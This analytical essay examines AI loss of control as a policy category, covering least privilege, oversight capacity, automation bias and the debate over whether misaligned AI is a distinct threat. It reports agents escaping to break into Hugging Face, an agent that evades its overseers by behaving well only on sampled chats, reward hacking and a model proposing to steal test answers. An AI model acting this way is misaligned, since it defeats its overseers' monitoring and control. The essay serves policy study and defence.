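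Affordances are the resources through which a system can affect the world, such as an email account or the ability to rent computers. Permissions determine what it may do with them. An agent might have access to a social media site but permission only to read posts. Stix and colleagues would grant only the affordances and permissions a task requires, a rule that computer security specialists call least privilege. Under this rule, the fuel agent could read stock levels and propose routes but could not alter the stock records or take a unit below its two-day reserve.

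Danzig also wanted designers to build limits in from the start, because adding them once people depend on a technology is costly and perhaps impossible. One model was Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, whose creators had set it to shut down after a certain time. Another was a checklist at IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm. Before starting a programme, staff had to ask whether they would regret developing the technology if someone leaked, stole or copied it.

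To apply least privilege, a deployer must work out which permissions a task needs. *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (Pistillo, Faraone and Herman, 2026) proposes a way to do this. The deployer tests an AI system on questions that resemble its future work, lists the access and permissions the system would need to act on its wrong answers, and then removes any that it would not need to act on the correct ones.

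In their example, an AI assistant at an intelligence agency receives 11 pages of handwritten notes from a top secret briefing. Only some lines carry a classification marking. An analyst with only a secret clearance asks for a summary. The right response is to propose markings for the unmarked lines, ask a human to check them and leave those lines out of the summary. If the assistant instead marked all those lines top secret, it might classify too much. If it marked them all unclassified, or summarised them without any marking, it might leak secrets.

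Pistillo and colleagues list ten permissions that the assistant might need to carry out the wrong answers. The right answer does not require two of them, editing the notes and summarising unmarked lines. Without those two, the assistant could not carry out any of the wrong answers but could still do its job.

The demonstration is neat, but it uses an invented question, and Pistillo and colleagues report no results from a real model. They acknowledge that such tests can be unrealistic or incomplete and that a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. The method also depends on the question writer's imagination. A writer who did not know how the army's database counted deliveries would be unlikely to write a question that exposed the fuel agent's error.

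Pistillo and colleagues classify the possible leak as an insider threat, which US government definitions extend to people who cause harm "wittingly or unwittingly". Security agencies evidently already call some accidents threats. They can therefore accept the accident view and still be involved, provided they stop looking for intent before they act.

### Planning for consequences whatever the cause

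Some limits will fail, and emergency managers already prepare for failures they cannot predict. Under the all-hazards principle, they plan for consequences such as mass casualties, contaminated water or a long blackout, and use the same core plan whatever the cause. A hospital needs working generators whether a storm, a saboteur or an AI system has cut the power. DHS used similar reasoning in 2011 when it assessed hurricanes, dam failures and bombs together.

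Danzig likewise urged the United States to presume that it would suffer accidents and to plan how to cope with them. He included accidents that begin abroad, since a pathogen or AI system that another country released by mistake could also harm the United States. Such planning can begin before experts agree on whether an AI system can have intentions.

The cause still matters if it remains active. Repair crews can restore power lines once a storm has passed, but an AI system that caused a blackout and still has access to the grid's controls could cause another as soon as they finish. Emergency planners usually add special instructions for hazards that need them, such as radiation, and they could do the same for AI without creating a new class of threat.

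### Whether a hazard can adapt

The main objection to the accident view is that a capable misaligned AI system might adapt to countermeasures. This is also the strongest argument for a third class of threat. When safety engineers combine safeguards, they usually assume that the hazard will not adapt. If two independent safeguards each fail 1 time in 100, both fail only 1 time in 10,000. But a system that could wait for one safeguard to fail and then defeat the other would raise the risk towards 1 in 100.

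Advocates of the accident view concede much of this. Stix and colleagues accept that future AI systems might persuade people to grant them more permissions, or find unforeseen ways around their limits. Danzig observed that nuclear weapons were easier to control because they cannot think, copy themselves or rewrite their own code. This difference weakens the comparison with nuclear safety.

Their best reply is that Leveson's method does not assume that the process being controlled is passive. Engineers have applied it to organisations, in which employees may hide mistakes and a chief executive must control thousands of people who together know far more than she does. Barrett and colleagues also consider deception in their own example, an AI agent that scans chats for bomb plots. If the agent knows how its overseers choose which chats to check, it can behave well on those and ignore plots in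 the others. The overseers could keep their sampling method secret and compare the agent's reports with intelligence from elsewhere. Similarly, the army could have soldiers measure the fuel tanks and record the results where the agent cannot change them.

These precautions work because they treat the agent as a possible opponent. Hiding the sampling method from the agent is what a security officer would do with a suspected spy. Safety engineers can therefore deal with a system that adapts, but only by borrowing methods designed for adversaries.

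Even then, the reply covers only systems that people can still monitor and stop. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems may deceive faster and on a larger scale than people can, and they did not analyse self-modifying systems or groups of agents. They leave open whether the method would work for AI far more capable than people. They suggest that if no set of controls could contain such a system, the analysis might at least show its designers that they should not build it.

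## The case against a separate category

Some people call loss of control a third class of threat and others call it an accident hazard, but both groups agree that governments should plan for it explicitly. Sceptics think it doesn't need its own category. They have at least five arguments, which often appear in the same speech or essay even though they rest on different assumptions and sometimes conflict.

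### Three forecasts

The Federation of American Scientists sorts opinion about the future of AI into three views. The "mirage" view is that AI is overhyped, as cryptocurrencies were, and that its current limits will last. The "normal technology" view is that AI is powerful but manageable, like steam or electricity, and will change society over decades. The "autonomous power" view is that AI systems may far exceed human abilities within years and become hard to control.

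The three views also differ on who acts. Under the mirage view, only people act, including the investors and officials who believe the hype. Under the normal technology view, the actor is often an organisation that has rebuilt its work around AI. Only under the autonomous power view can an AI system itself become an actor, as the strict definition of a threat requires.

| Argument against a separate category | Forecast it needs |
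|---|---|
| Institutions slow AI down and keep control of it | Normal technology |
| Existing agencies already deal with the harms | None, provided that defences keep up |
| Falling behind China is the greater danger | Normal technology or autonomous power |
| Calling AI an actor shifts blame from companies | None |
| A security label concentrates power and distracts from present harms | None |

Rapid progress in AI would therefore damage the first argument but would not refute the others.

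### Institutions that slow AI down

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the first argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They describe AI as a tool that people can and should control, and say that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They do not deny that AI could transform the economy, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they stress that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

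The argument depends on how long it takes to turn a new AI method into products and get people to use them. A new method can appear suddenly, but organisations take years to change how they work. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity barely affected productivity statistics, because factories first had to change their layout and reorganise their staff.

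Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. A sepsis prediction system that the software company Epic sold to hospitals shows why caution is sensible. It had seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which reveals the diagnosis in old records but doesn't help detect sepsis in a patient who hasn't been diagnosed.

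Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between AI systems gaining power as their capabilities grow, which might happen, and that power then leading to loss of control, which also might. Many safety researchers expect AI systems to gain power and try to make sure that powerful systems will have the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from gaining power, through audits, monitoring and automatic cut-outs. They expect companies to do much of this out of self-interest, and point to Cruise, a self-driving car company that fell behind its safer rival Waymo partly because it lost its licence. They also expect that an AI system would have to prove itself on minor tasks before anyone trusted it with major ones. In their view, if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws on the way, its makers would shut it down and redesign it.

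They also predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. This prediction matters because a system that could persuade its supervisors to give it access would bypass many of the controls.

Narayanan and Kapoor leave out military AI, which they say involves classified capabilities and needs its own analysis. Their optimistic conclusions therefore do not cover the armed forces, where pressure to adopt AI quickly may be greatest.

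The incidents of summer 2026 exposed another gap in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which held that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, not while developers are building it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the July break-in mainly to a research model that only the company used. Slow adoption cannot protect against a system that escapes before it reaches the market. Early failures also did not lead to a quick redesign. In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport notes that an OpenAI employee admitted worrying incidents had preceded the break-in.

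*AI is not normal technology* objects more generally that even if the effects of AI arrive gradually at first, this would not show that AI resembles earlier technologies. A gradual start is compatible with all three forecasts, except perhaps the most extreme versions of autonomous power.

Narayanan and Kapoor responded to the incidents in September 2026 with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, an essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They say that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but that controlling AI agents "is not a solved problem". They argue that people will keep control of more capable agents only if they invest enough in new research, in turning that research into usable tools, and in changing companies so that staff use them. Narayanan and Kapoor remain "cautiously optimistic", but their position is more demanding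 than it was in 2025, because control now depends on work that nobody has yet done.

Narayanan and Kapoor have not accepted that AI systems will soon take over AI research, the route to loss of control that Hendrycks and colleagues fear most. Their *At a glance* lists an essay from August 2026 arguing from two case studies that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. Two cases are too few to show how long that will last. By contrast, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told a summit in November 2026 that "significant loss of control events" were already happening in cyberspace and could easily occur in financial markets, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

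### Harms that already have agencies

An AI system that caused a disaster would have to do so through something like a pathogen, a computer intrusion or a weapon, and governments already have public health services, cybersecurity agencies and armed forces to deal with those. A separate category would duplicate their work.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply this reasoning to biological weapons. They expect terrorists to find some use for AI, but say that this "does not make bioterror an AI risk", any more than online information makes it an internet risk. A terrorist with a chatbot's help still needs materials, laboratory equipment and practical skill. Their later essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) recommends focusing defences on these practical requirements, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous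 materials, because such measures work whoever designed the pathogen. They had already extended the argument to misalignment in 2025, saying that hardened infrastructure and better cybersecurity would also protect people against an AI system that acted on its own.

Opponents of a separate category cite the early internet as a precedent. Worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and 15-year-olds took leading shopping sites offline. Software makers responded by improving their browsers and operating systems and paying people who reported flaws, and governments did not restrict access to computers. Automated tools have long found such flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download these tools, but they came to be used mainly for defence.

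The argument does not require AI to progress slowly, but it does require defences to improve as fast as the means of attack. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an attacker can use a new capability at once, without waiting for an organisation to adopt it. An escaped AI agent would not have to wait either. They concede that many schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended, and they call governments' record on resilience underwhelming. The agencies the argument relies on exist, but they do not yet do everything it requires.

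Supporters of a separate category also reply that each agency covers one effect and none covers the cause. A health service can contain an outbreak but has no authority over an AI developer. If the same AI system attacked a hospital, a bank and an electricity company, three sets of officials could each repair the damage in their own sector while the system attacked a fourth. The Federation of American Scientists found in its meetings with experts that AI risk does not fall within any single domain. The journalists Sanger and Volz report a similar problem in Congress, where no single committee is well placed to take the lead on AI.

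The gap described in the reply is real, but a new category of threat is only one way to fill it. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created a council to watch for dangers that no single financial regulator was responsible for. A similar body for AI could combine the separate agencies' reports and contact the developer without first deciding whether an AI system can be an adversary.

### The race with China

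In September 2026 a reporter asked President Donald Trump whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he answered. Sanger and Volz report that he worried instead that "if we don't win AI" the United States would be in "a very bad position", and added that the country was ahead of China by "a pretty good period". The same week, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, spoke of balancing innovation with security, by which he meant keeping the technology away from adversaries. He did not directly address the agents that had broken loose.

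Others attacked the motives of the people raising the alarm. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, dismissed the warnings of Jacob Coxon, an engineer who had resigned from the AI company Anthropic, as a media operation "designed to scare the public" into accepting heavy regulation. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said that the cybersecurity industry had stirred up the fear. Nvidia sells the chips that run AI systems, so he has an interest in the matter too. Even if the warnings are self-serving, they may still be correct. Former officials told Sanger and Volz that some administration staff wanted to do more about AI safety but were afraid to cross the president.

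The China argument works only if the AI race is worth winning. If AI is a mirage, there is little to lose by coming second. If it is a normal technology, a lead matters, but Narayanan and Kapoor observe that talk of a race focuses on building models, while most of the benefit comes from using them. If AI becomes an autonomous power, a lead might be decisive, and the danger of losing control would be greatest for the same reason. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the boldest hopes for AI and the worst fears about it start from the same premise.

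*AI is not normal technology* accepts that premise but still opposes slowing down. It argues that because AI is unlike earlier technologies, the United States must not hold back its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks. This is a better argument than the president's because it does not require dismissing the danger.

Loss of control could still need its own category even if China ranks above it as a threat. Governments plan for several dangers at once, and an agency could collect incident reports and prepare for emergencies while developers worked at full speed. The argument for putting China first is stronger against a pause or a licensing system, which could slow the United States down, but its proponents would still have to answer Danzig's point that superior technology does not prevent accidents with that technology.

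### Who gets the blame

Calling an AI system a threat suggests that the system is to blame for what it does. Newport thinks this lets companies off too lightly, and he bases his case on how the hacking agents work. A program called a harness sends a language model a description of a task and prompts it for the next step. The harness carries out the model's text reply as best it can, sends back the result and prompts the model again, sometimes for days without supervision. Newport argues that language models learn to produce plausible text, and that a plausible next step may still be unacceptable. A model may suggest stealing the answers to a security test because that is a plausible reply, even though a junior engineer would know that it defeats the purpose of the test.

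He compares this to strapping a weedwhacker to a dog and hoping it will tidy the garden. If the dog jumped the fence and damaged cars, people would blame whoever attached the weedwhacker rather than say the dog had gone rogue. He calls the companies' conduct "spectacularly negligent" and suspects that they would rather have the public frightened than angry.

Other commentators reached similar conclusions after the incidents. Mint's *Thinking of AI agents as digital humans is convenient* warned that words such as "ambition" and "loyalty" hide what drives the agents. Raghavan and Schneier (2026), in *AIs as Modern Genies*, describe an agent that did its job in a way nobody wanted, getting someone into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. Archer (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, also rejects the word "rogue" but accepts that the systems pose risks. Companies, meanwhile,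 have tended to describe the incidents as news about AI in general. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" for the world as well as for itself, according to The Indian Express' *How 'rogue' AI agents became a 'warning shot' about humans losing control*.

Newport's argument about negligence is stronger than his argument about the technical cause. He contrasts the hacking agents with AI systems that have never gone rogue, including AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and Cicero, which plays the board game Diplomacy. But both systems are limited to narrow tasks, so their good behaviour may reflect how little they can do. He also gives little weight to training that rewards a system for reaching a goal over many steps, which Narayanan and Kapoor single out as a notorious source of misalignment. In one well-known case, a program that was supposed to win a boat race learned to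 circle the same targets for points instead of finishing. Such a fault is more worrying than unpredictable text because it pushes the system in the same direction every time.

AI as Normal Technology sensibly argues that companies should be liable for what their agents do and that lawmakers should make this clear. As with Siskind's similar argument, liability does more to prevent an escape than to end one. It also works less well when the damage exceeds what any company could pay, or when victims cannot prove which system caused it. Lawmakers drafting a new category could learn from Newport to avoid describing AI as the culprit. Otherwise, a developer might claim in court that its product had acted alone.

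### What a security label would cost

Political scientists use the word "securitization" for presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that governments can take measures people would otherwise reject. Narayanan and Kapoor feared something similar in 2025. They wrote that defending against superintelligence would require humanity to unite against "a common enemy", with central control over AI. They worry more about people using AI for their own ends, and think the best protection is to spread power out, often by making capable AI more widely available.

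Their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute calls a government measure "extraordinary" if it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens some who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency order. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. They recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. They argue that controls on AI would be harder to maintain than controls on nuclear weapons because AI has no scarce ingredient like enriched uranium. Governments would have to keep asking for more power as the controls weakened.

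Secrecy could also do damage. If only a few companies can build the best models, only their researchers have the access that some safety research needs, and government classification would leave even fewer people with that access. Much of what the public knows about the Hugging Face break-in comes from a review that outside investigators published in August 2026. The review might have stayed secret if an intelligence agency had taken over the case.

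A security label may also draw attention away from harms that are already happening. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), written a year before the incidents, accepts that highly capable AI could pose extreme risks but argues that more urgent harms should come first, especially while research money is short. People who hold the mirage view also worry that officials will neglect fraud, bias and systems that do not work. The strength of this objection depends on how much work on current harms competes with work on loss of control, and better tests of AI systems would help with both.

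The journalist Derek Thompson accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the labour market but disagrees with them about extraordinary measures. He argues that AI develops dangerous abilities that even its makers do not foresee, which would justify keeping some products off the market. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to build resilience, but they admit that American government is bad at the patient, many-sided work this requires. If the government does not improve, they say, it will end up taking extraordinary measures that are more burdensome and less effective.

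A separate category does not require any of these measures. DHS assessed dam failures alongside nuclear terrorism without putting intelligence agencies in charge of dams. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support early warning systems, compulsory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, and a civilian agency could run all of these openly.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to burdening people who are not responsible fits misuse much better than loss of control. When a terrorist misuses a model, limits on the developer fall on a company that did not carry out the attack. But the developer is responsible if its own agents break into another company, as Narayanan and Kapoor now insist. Limits on that developer are much easier to justify, and in September 2026 the two moved some way towards supporting them. AI as Normal Technology calls for standards on how AI companies govern themselves,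 to slow an industry that still likes to "move fast and break things".

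## How dependence on automation takes control away from people

In a passive loss of control, an AI system's owners keep the legal right to overrule it or switch it off but lose the practical ability to do so. This can happen without the system escaping or disobeying anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues expect it to happen through a long series of sensible decisions, each saving time or money, until people no longer manage the economy.

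### How an advantage becomes a necessity

The process usually starts when one organisation automates a task and becomes faster or cheaper than its rivals. A bank whose software approves loans in seconds will take customers from a bank whose staff need three days. The slower bank may have good reasons for its caution, but it automates too because it is losing business. Neither bank then has an advantage, and neither can go back to staff approvals without losing customers to the other.

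When one department works at machine speed, the departments that supply it or check its work have to automate more to keep up. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine AI systems that start with emails and administrative work and later run supply chains too large for any person to follow. The Federation of American Scientists says some agencies measure success by how many AI systems they field or how quickly they field them, which rewards officials for deploying systems before anyone has tested them properly.

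Meanwhile, staff get less practice. The Federation describes a feedback loop in which people who rely on automation become worse at doing the work themselves, and so rely on it more. The 2009 crash of Air France flight 447 shows how dangerous this can be. Ice blocked the airliner's speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected, as it was designed to do. The aircraft was still flyable, but the pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at that altitude with unreliable speed readings. They pulled the nose up until the wings stalled, and all 228 people on board died.

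In the last step, switching the system off would do too much harm. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this with electricity grids, which societies could shut down in theory but not in practice. They expect the armed forces to face the same problem, because a country that removed AI from its military would be weaker than its rivals.

Competitive pressure to automate varies between organisations. Narayanan and Kapoor found that organisations often adopt new methods slowly where mistakes are dangerous. The pressure is strongest where speed brings an immediate advantage and errors are rare or come to light late, as in share trading. A water company with no competitors has much less reason to hurry, although it may still automate to save money.

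### Six hundred decisions an hour

Suppose a national health service uses an AI system to decide which hospital gets which delivery of medicines. The system makes 600 decisions an hour, and a person needs two minutes to check one.

600 decisions × 2 minutes = 1,200 minutes of checking = one hour's work for 20 people

If the service has only two reviewers on duty, they can check 60 of the system's 600 decisions an hour, and the other 90% go unreviewed. If demand grows and the system starts making 1,200 decisions an hour, the same two people can check only 5% of them, even though nobody has cut the oversight budget.

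Suppose also that one decision in 100 is wrong, which makes six mistakes an hour. Two reviewers who check a random sample will see an average of 0.6 mistakes an hour, or one every 100 minutes. If software could instead pick out a risky 10% of decisions that contained 80% of the mistakes, the reviewers would see 4.8 of the six. But the software would then determine what people look at, and they would never see a mistake it did not flag.

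*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of human oversight. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, a person "on the loop" monitors the system and steps in when something looks wrong, and a person "over the loop" sets the objectives and reviews overall results. Review over the loop can handle any number of decisions, but it detects harm to individuals late. The work therefore recommends combining all three according to the stakes. A health service with two reviewers, for example, could require a person to approve every delivery of certain critical drugs. The reviewers could manage this as long as those drugs made up no more than a tenth of all decisions.

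Having enough human reviewers might not keep people in control of AI, because reviewers can miss dangerous actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. But in Anthropic's test with dangerous commands, human testers caught only 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%, according to a summary on the blog of Hyrax, a software vendor. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

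The number of reviewers is a poor measure of how much control they have. At two minutes a decision, each of the 20 reviewers in the health service would reach their fiftieth decision after an hour and 40 minutes. If they then caught only 5% of mistakes, together they would stop 0.3 mistakes an hour, half as many as two fully alert reviewers checking a random sample. Reviewing medicine deliveries is different from reviewing computer commands, so the real catch rate could be much better or worse.

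When Claude Code proposes a plan, the same users reject it 39% of the time. This suggests that people do use their judgement when they have something substantial to judge. Organisations could therefore ask staff to review a few important decisions properly instead of hundreds of small ones.

Users also hand over more control as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users give it more freedom, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Growing trust only partly explains this, because experienced users also set more ambitious tasks and the product has improved.

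### The rising cost of switching off

Before the health service automated, each shift had 40 planners who could each decide on 15 deliveries an hour, for the same total of 600. Suppose that half of the people who know the job leave every two years and nobody trains replacements.

| Years since automation | Planners per shift who can still do the job | Decisions they can make per hour | Deliveries left undecided per day of shutdown |
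|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 600 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 300 | 7,200 |
| 4 | 10 | 150 | 10,800 |
| 6 | 5 | 75 | 12,600 |

If each undecided delivery costs $500 on average, a one-day shutdown costs nothing extra at the start, $3.6 million after two years and $6.3 million after six.

Suppose managers think there is a 20% chance that the system has a hidden fault that would do $10 million of damage a day. The expected damage is then $2 million a day. In the first weeks they would switch the system off and investigate. Two years later they would leave it running, because a shutdown would cost more than the expected damage. They would have to be at least 36% sure of the fault before a shutdown made financial sense, and after six years at least 63% sure. The managers need more and more evidence to justify a shutdown, even though nobody has deceived them or resisted their orders.

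The example somewhat overstates the harm, because the remaining planners would deal with urgent deliveries first, but it also leaves out growth in demand and the time it takes to train new planners. It also assumes that the people who understand the system work for the health service. The Federation of American Scientists warns that public bodies often depend on contractors for this expertise, so the staff who use a system may not know how it works.

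The health service could keep the cost down by retaining 20 planners and having them run deliveries by hand one day a month. A private company that did this would have an expense its rivals didn't. Regulators could remove that disadvantage by requiring every company to keep enough trained staff.

An organisation that cannot function without an AI system is also vulnerable to anyone who can shut that system down. AI systems need electricity, fast communications and often a commercial cloud provider. The Federation notes that attackers in Ukraine and Iran have targeted data centres and cables. A power company that came to rely on cloud-based AI might need it to restore electricity after a blackout, when the AI itself might have no power. In a crisis, the armed forces and civilian users might also compete for the same computing power, and the Federation says it is not always clear who would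 get it.

### How far armed forces rely on AI

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report in *What is Human in Judgment?* that most military AI systems that advise people on decisions are still in research and development. But some are already central to how wars are fought. Ukraine uses Delta, GisArta and Kropyva to combine data from battlefield sensors and recommend actions. Israel has used Gospel and Lavender to recommend targets in Gaza.

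The Maven Smart System helps American forces identify targets. Before 2026, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 people. During the American and Israeli war against Iran in 2026, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes rather than hours or days. Kahn and colleagues say such systems were a key part of how the United States attacked thousands of targets in a short time.

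Commanders still made the decisions, so this does not show that they had lost control. But if Maven failed during a campaign, 20 people could not do the work of 2,000. Commanders would have to attack far fewer targets or approve them with much less information, and either would be hard to accept in a war they had planned around the faster pace.

Lavender shows that reliance on automation can also be a matter of policy. Early reports claimed that its operators had only seconds to approve a strike. Kahn and colleagues think this claim was probably wrong, and that Israel's use of the system reflected how much uncertainty its commanders would accept. If so, training the operators better would not have solved the problem, because they were following their superiors' rules.

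In some cases a person cannot react in time. Kelly's examples are Israel's Iron Dome and the guns that defend American warships against missiles at close range. He considers automation reasonable here because engineers can define the situation precisely in advance. He is more worried about strategic decisions in China, whose leaders have complained that many of their officers cannot judge a situation, make operational decisions or handle the unexpected. Kelly wonders whether Xi Jinping might come to trust AI more than his generals, but he admits that Chinese doctrine rules this out, and he offers no evidence that it is happening.

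Outsiders can rarely check how much a country relies on AI. The Federation of American Scientists points out that governments can say a human makes the final decision without being able to prove it. A government may also not know how carefully its own officers review what the software recommends.

### Four failures and what people could do

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot's computer had mistaken the aircraft for enemy missiles. In the first case, the crew had the authority to hold fire, but they had about a minute to decide and no working link to their headquarters. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents to several human and machine failures, including an established practice of defaulting to the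 automated settings. Human oversight failed because the crews, who were there to catch such errors, lacked the time and information to do so.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched one nuclear missile and then four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, could not launch a counterattack himself, but his report would go to people who could. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Petrov knew that the system was new, he doubted that the Americans would start a war with only five missiles, and Soviet ground radar had not confirmed the launch. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds.

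Oversight only just worked in 1983. Petrov had a few minutes, a second source of information and enough technical knowledge to doubt the machine. Dependence on automation tends to remove all three. Another officer on duty that night might have passed the warning on.

In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by almost 1,000 points, about 9%, and recovered most of the loss within minutes. American regulators found that one large investor had started an automated program to sell about $4.1 billion of contracts tied to share prices. The program was set only to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs began passing the contracts back and forth, which raised the volume, and the selling program sped up in response.

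People could have set a price limit beforehand, and the exchanges cancelled thousands of trades at absurd prices afterwards, but during the worst seconds people could do almost nothing. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading for five seconds, after which prices began to recover. The investor's choice of a dangerous rule was also a failure of oversight, but the remedy was more automation, which people had designed in advance.

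On 19 July 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but computers that had already crashed could not receive the correction, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Automation had replaced human judgement only in accepting updates, so the outage mainly shows how fragile organisations become when they all use the same software. Thousands of organisations could likewise come to rely on a handful of AI models, and one bad update could then affect their decisions as well as their computers.

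### Experiments on automation bias

Cases like these show that people sometimes trust a machine too much, but not how often. Horowitz and Kahn studied this with 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to decide whether the aircraft in each of ten pictures was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received advice they believed came from an AI system or a human analyst, either well tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

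Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. The estimated chance of changing an answer after advice from the AI system was 20% among participants who knew least about AI, 25% among those with moderate knowledge and 16% among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while more knowledge makes them careful.

However, these figures count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so they do not measure automation bias directly. Participants also got only 2.65 of five practice pictures right on average, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice.

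Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets from the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. This time they counted mistakes, using only the easier pictures, where participants could see the right answer without help. The cadets followed wrong advice from the AI system in 3.9% of all trials and the civilians in 9.0%. When only trials with wrong advice were counted, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

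The cadets still made the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice because it comes from a machine. They rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials, about as often as the civilians (45.1%). People in this experiment were far more likely to ignore the AI system when it was right than to follow it when it was wrong.

Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may explain the cadets' better results, but they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of practice pictures right, compared with 52% for the civilians, although the difference in bias remained after the researchers adjusted for this. The civilians had also taken the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

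Automation bias varies with working conditions and people's attitudes to AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI. They corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort, and people who liked AI also corrected fewer. Evidence on time pressure is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, cites one experiment in which people relied more on automation when they were short of time and another in which they relied on it less.

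An older review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more of these errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Better AI may therefore not solve the problem, because people become less likely to notice a system's mistakes as those mistakes become rarer.

None of these experiments tests the whole mechanism. The cadets typically finished in 12 minutes, while dependence builds up over years. They also gave their own answer before seeing the advice, whereas a busy reviewer usually sees the machine's answer first. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine has raised no alarm. These errors are the greater danger for the health service, since 90% of its decisions never reach a person.

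### When automation is safer

Automation often prevents accidents, and people who take control back can make things worse. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board, nearly 100 times as many as died in the two Patriot accidents. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its assessment.

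Some of the best safety devices work because they do not wait for a person to act. American F-16 fighters have a system that takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, for example because the pilot has blacked out. It pulls the aircraft up and returns control to the pilot after a few seconds. The US Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots.

Anthropic makes a similar case for the automated checks in Claude Code, which are now on by default and screen most commands in place of the user. Hyrax reports that the checks blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the test, or 89%, and that their performance did not decline over a session. Anthropic says they matched or beat human review on every measure it tested. The company benefits from this conclusion because customers who use the feature produce about 25% more code changes, but the gap between 89%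 and 13.6% is too large to dismiss for that reason.

If machines review better than tired people, requiring human approval for everything may lead to more deaths. But reducing the average number of accidents may not make the worst accident less severe. A thousand human dispatchers make different mistakes at different times, and colleagues can usually compensate. If they all rely on one system, there may be far fewer mistakes until a fault affects all of them at once. Automatic checks also don't preserve the skills people would need when that happens. Regulators therefore have to ask whether people could manage if the system failed, as well as whether it is safer in normal use.

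### Whether dependence needs a trigger to kill

In the worst case, a society would depend on AI to distribute food, medicine and electricity. People disagree about whether this dependence could cause mass deaths by itself or only after something else went wrong.

Stix and colleagues consider loss of control implausible without a malfunction, which in their terms includes misalignment. The malfunction would trigger a disaster from a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has enough capability and access to cause one. People can create this state by giving AI systems important jobs because they misjudge the risk, want the benefits or fear falling behind. Highly advanced AI systems could also create it by obtaining access that nobody meant to give them.

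The time before the spark has been called "suspended" loss of control. People may not know that they are in this state, or what is preventing a disaster. Every upgrade or new permission changes the risk, so a system that has been safe for five years may not be safe after the next update.

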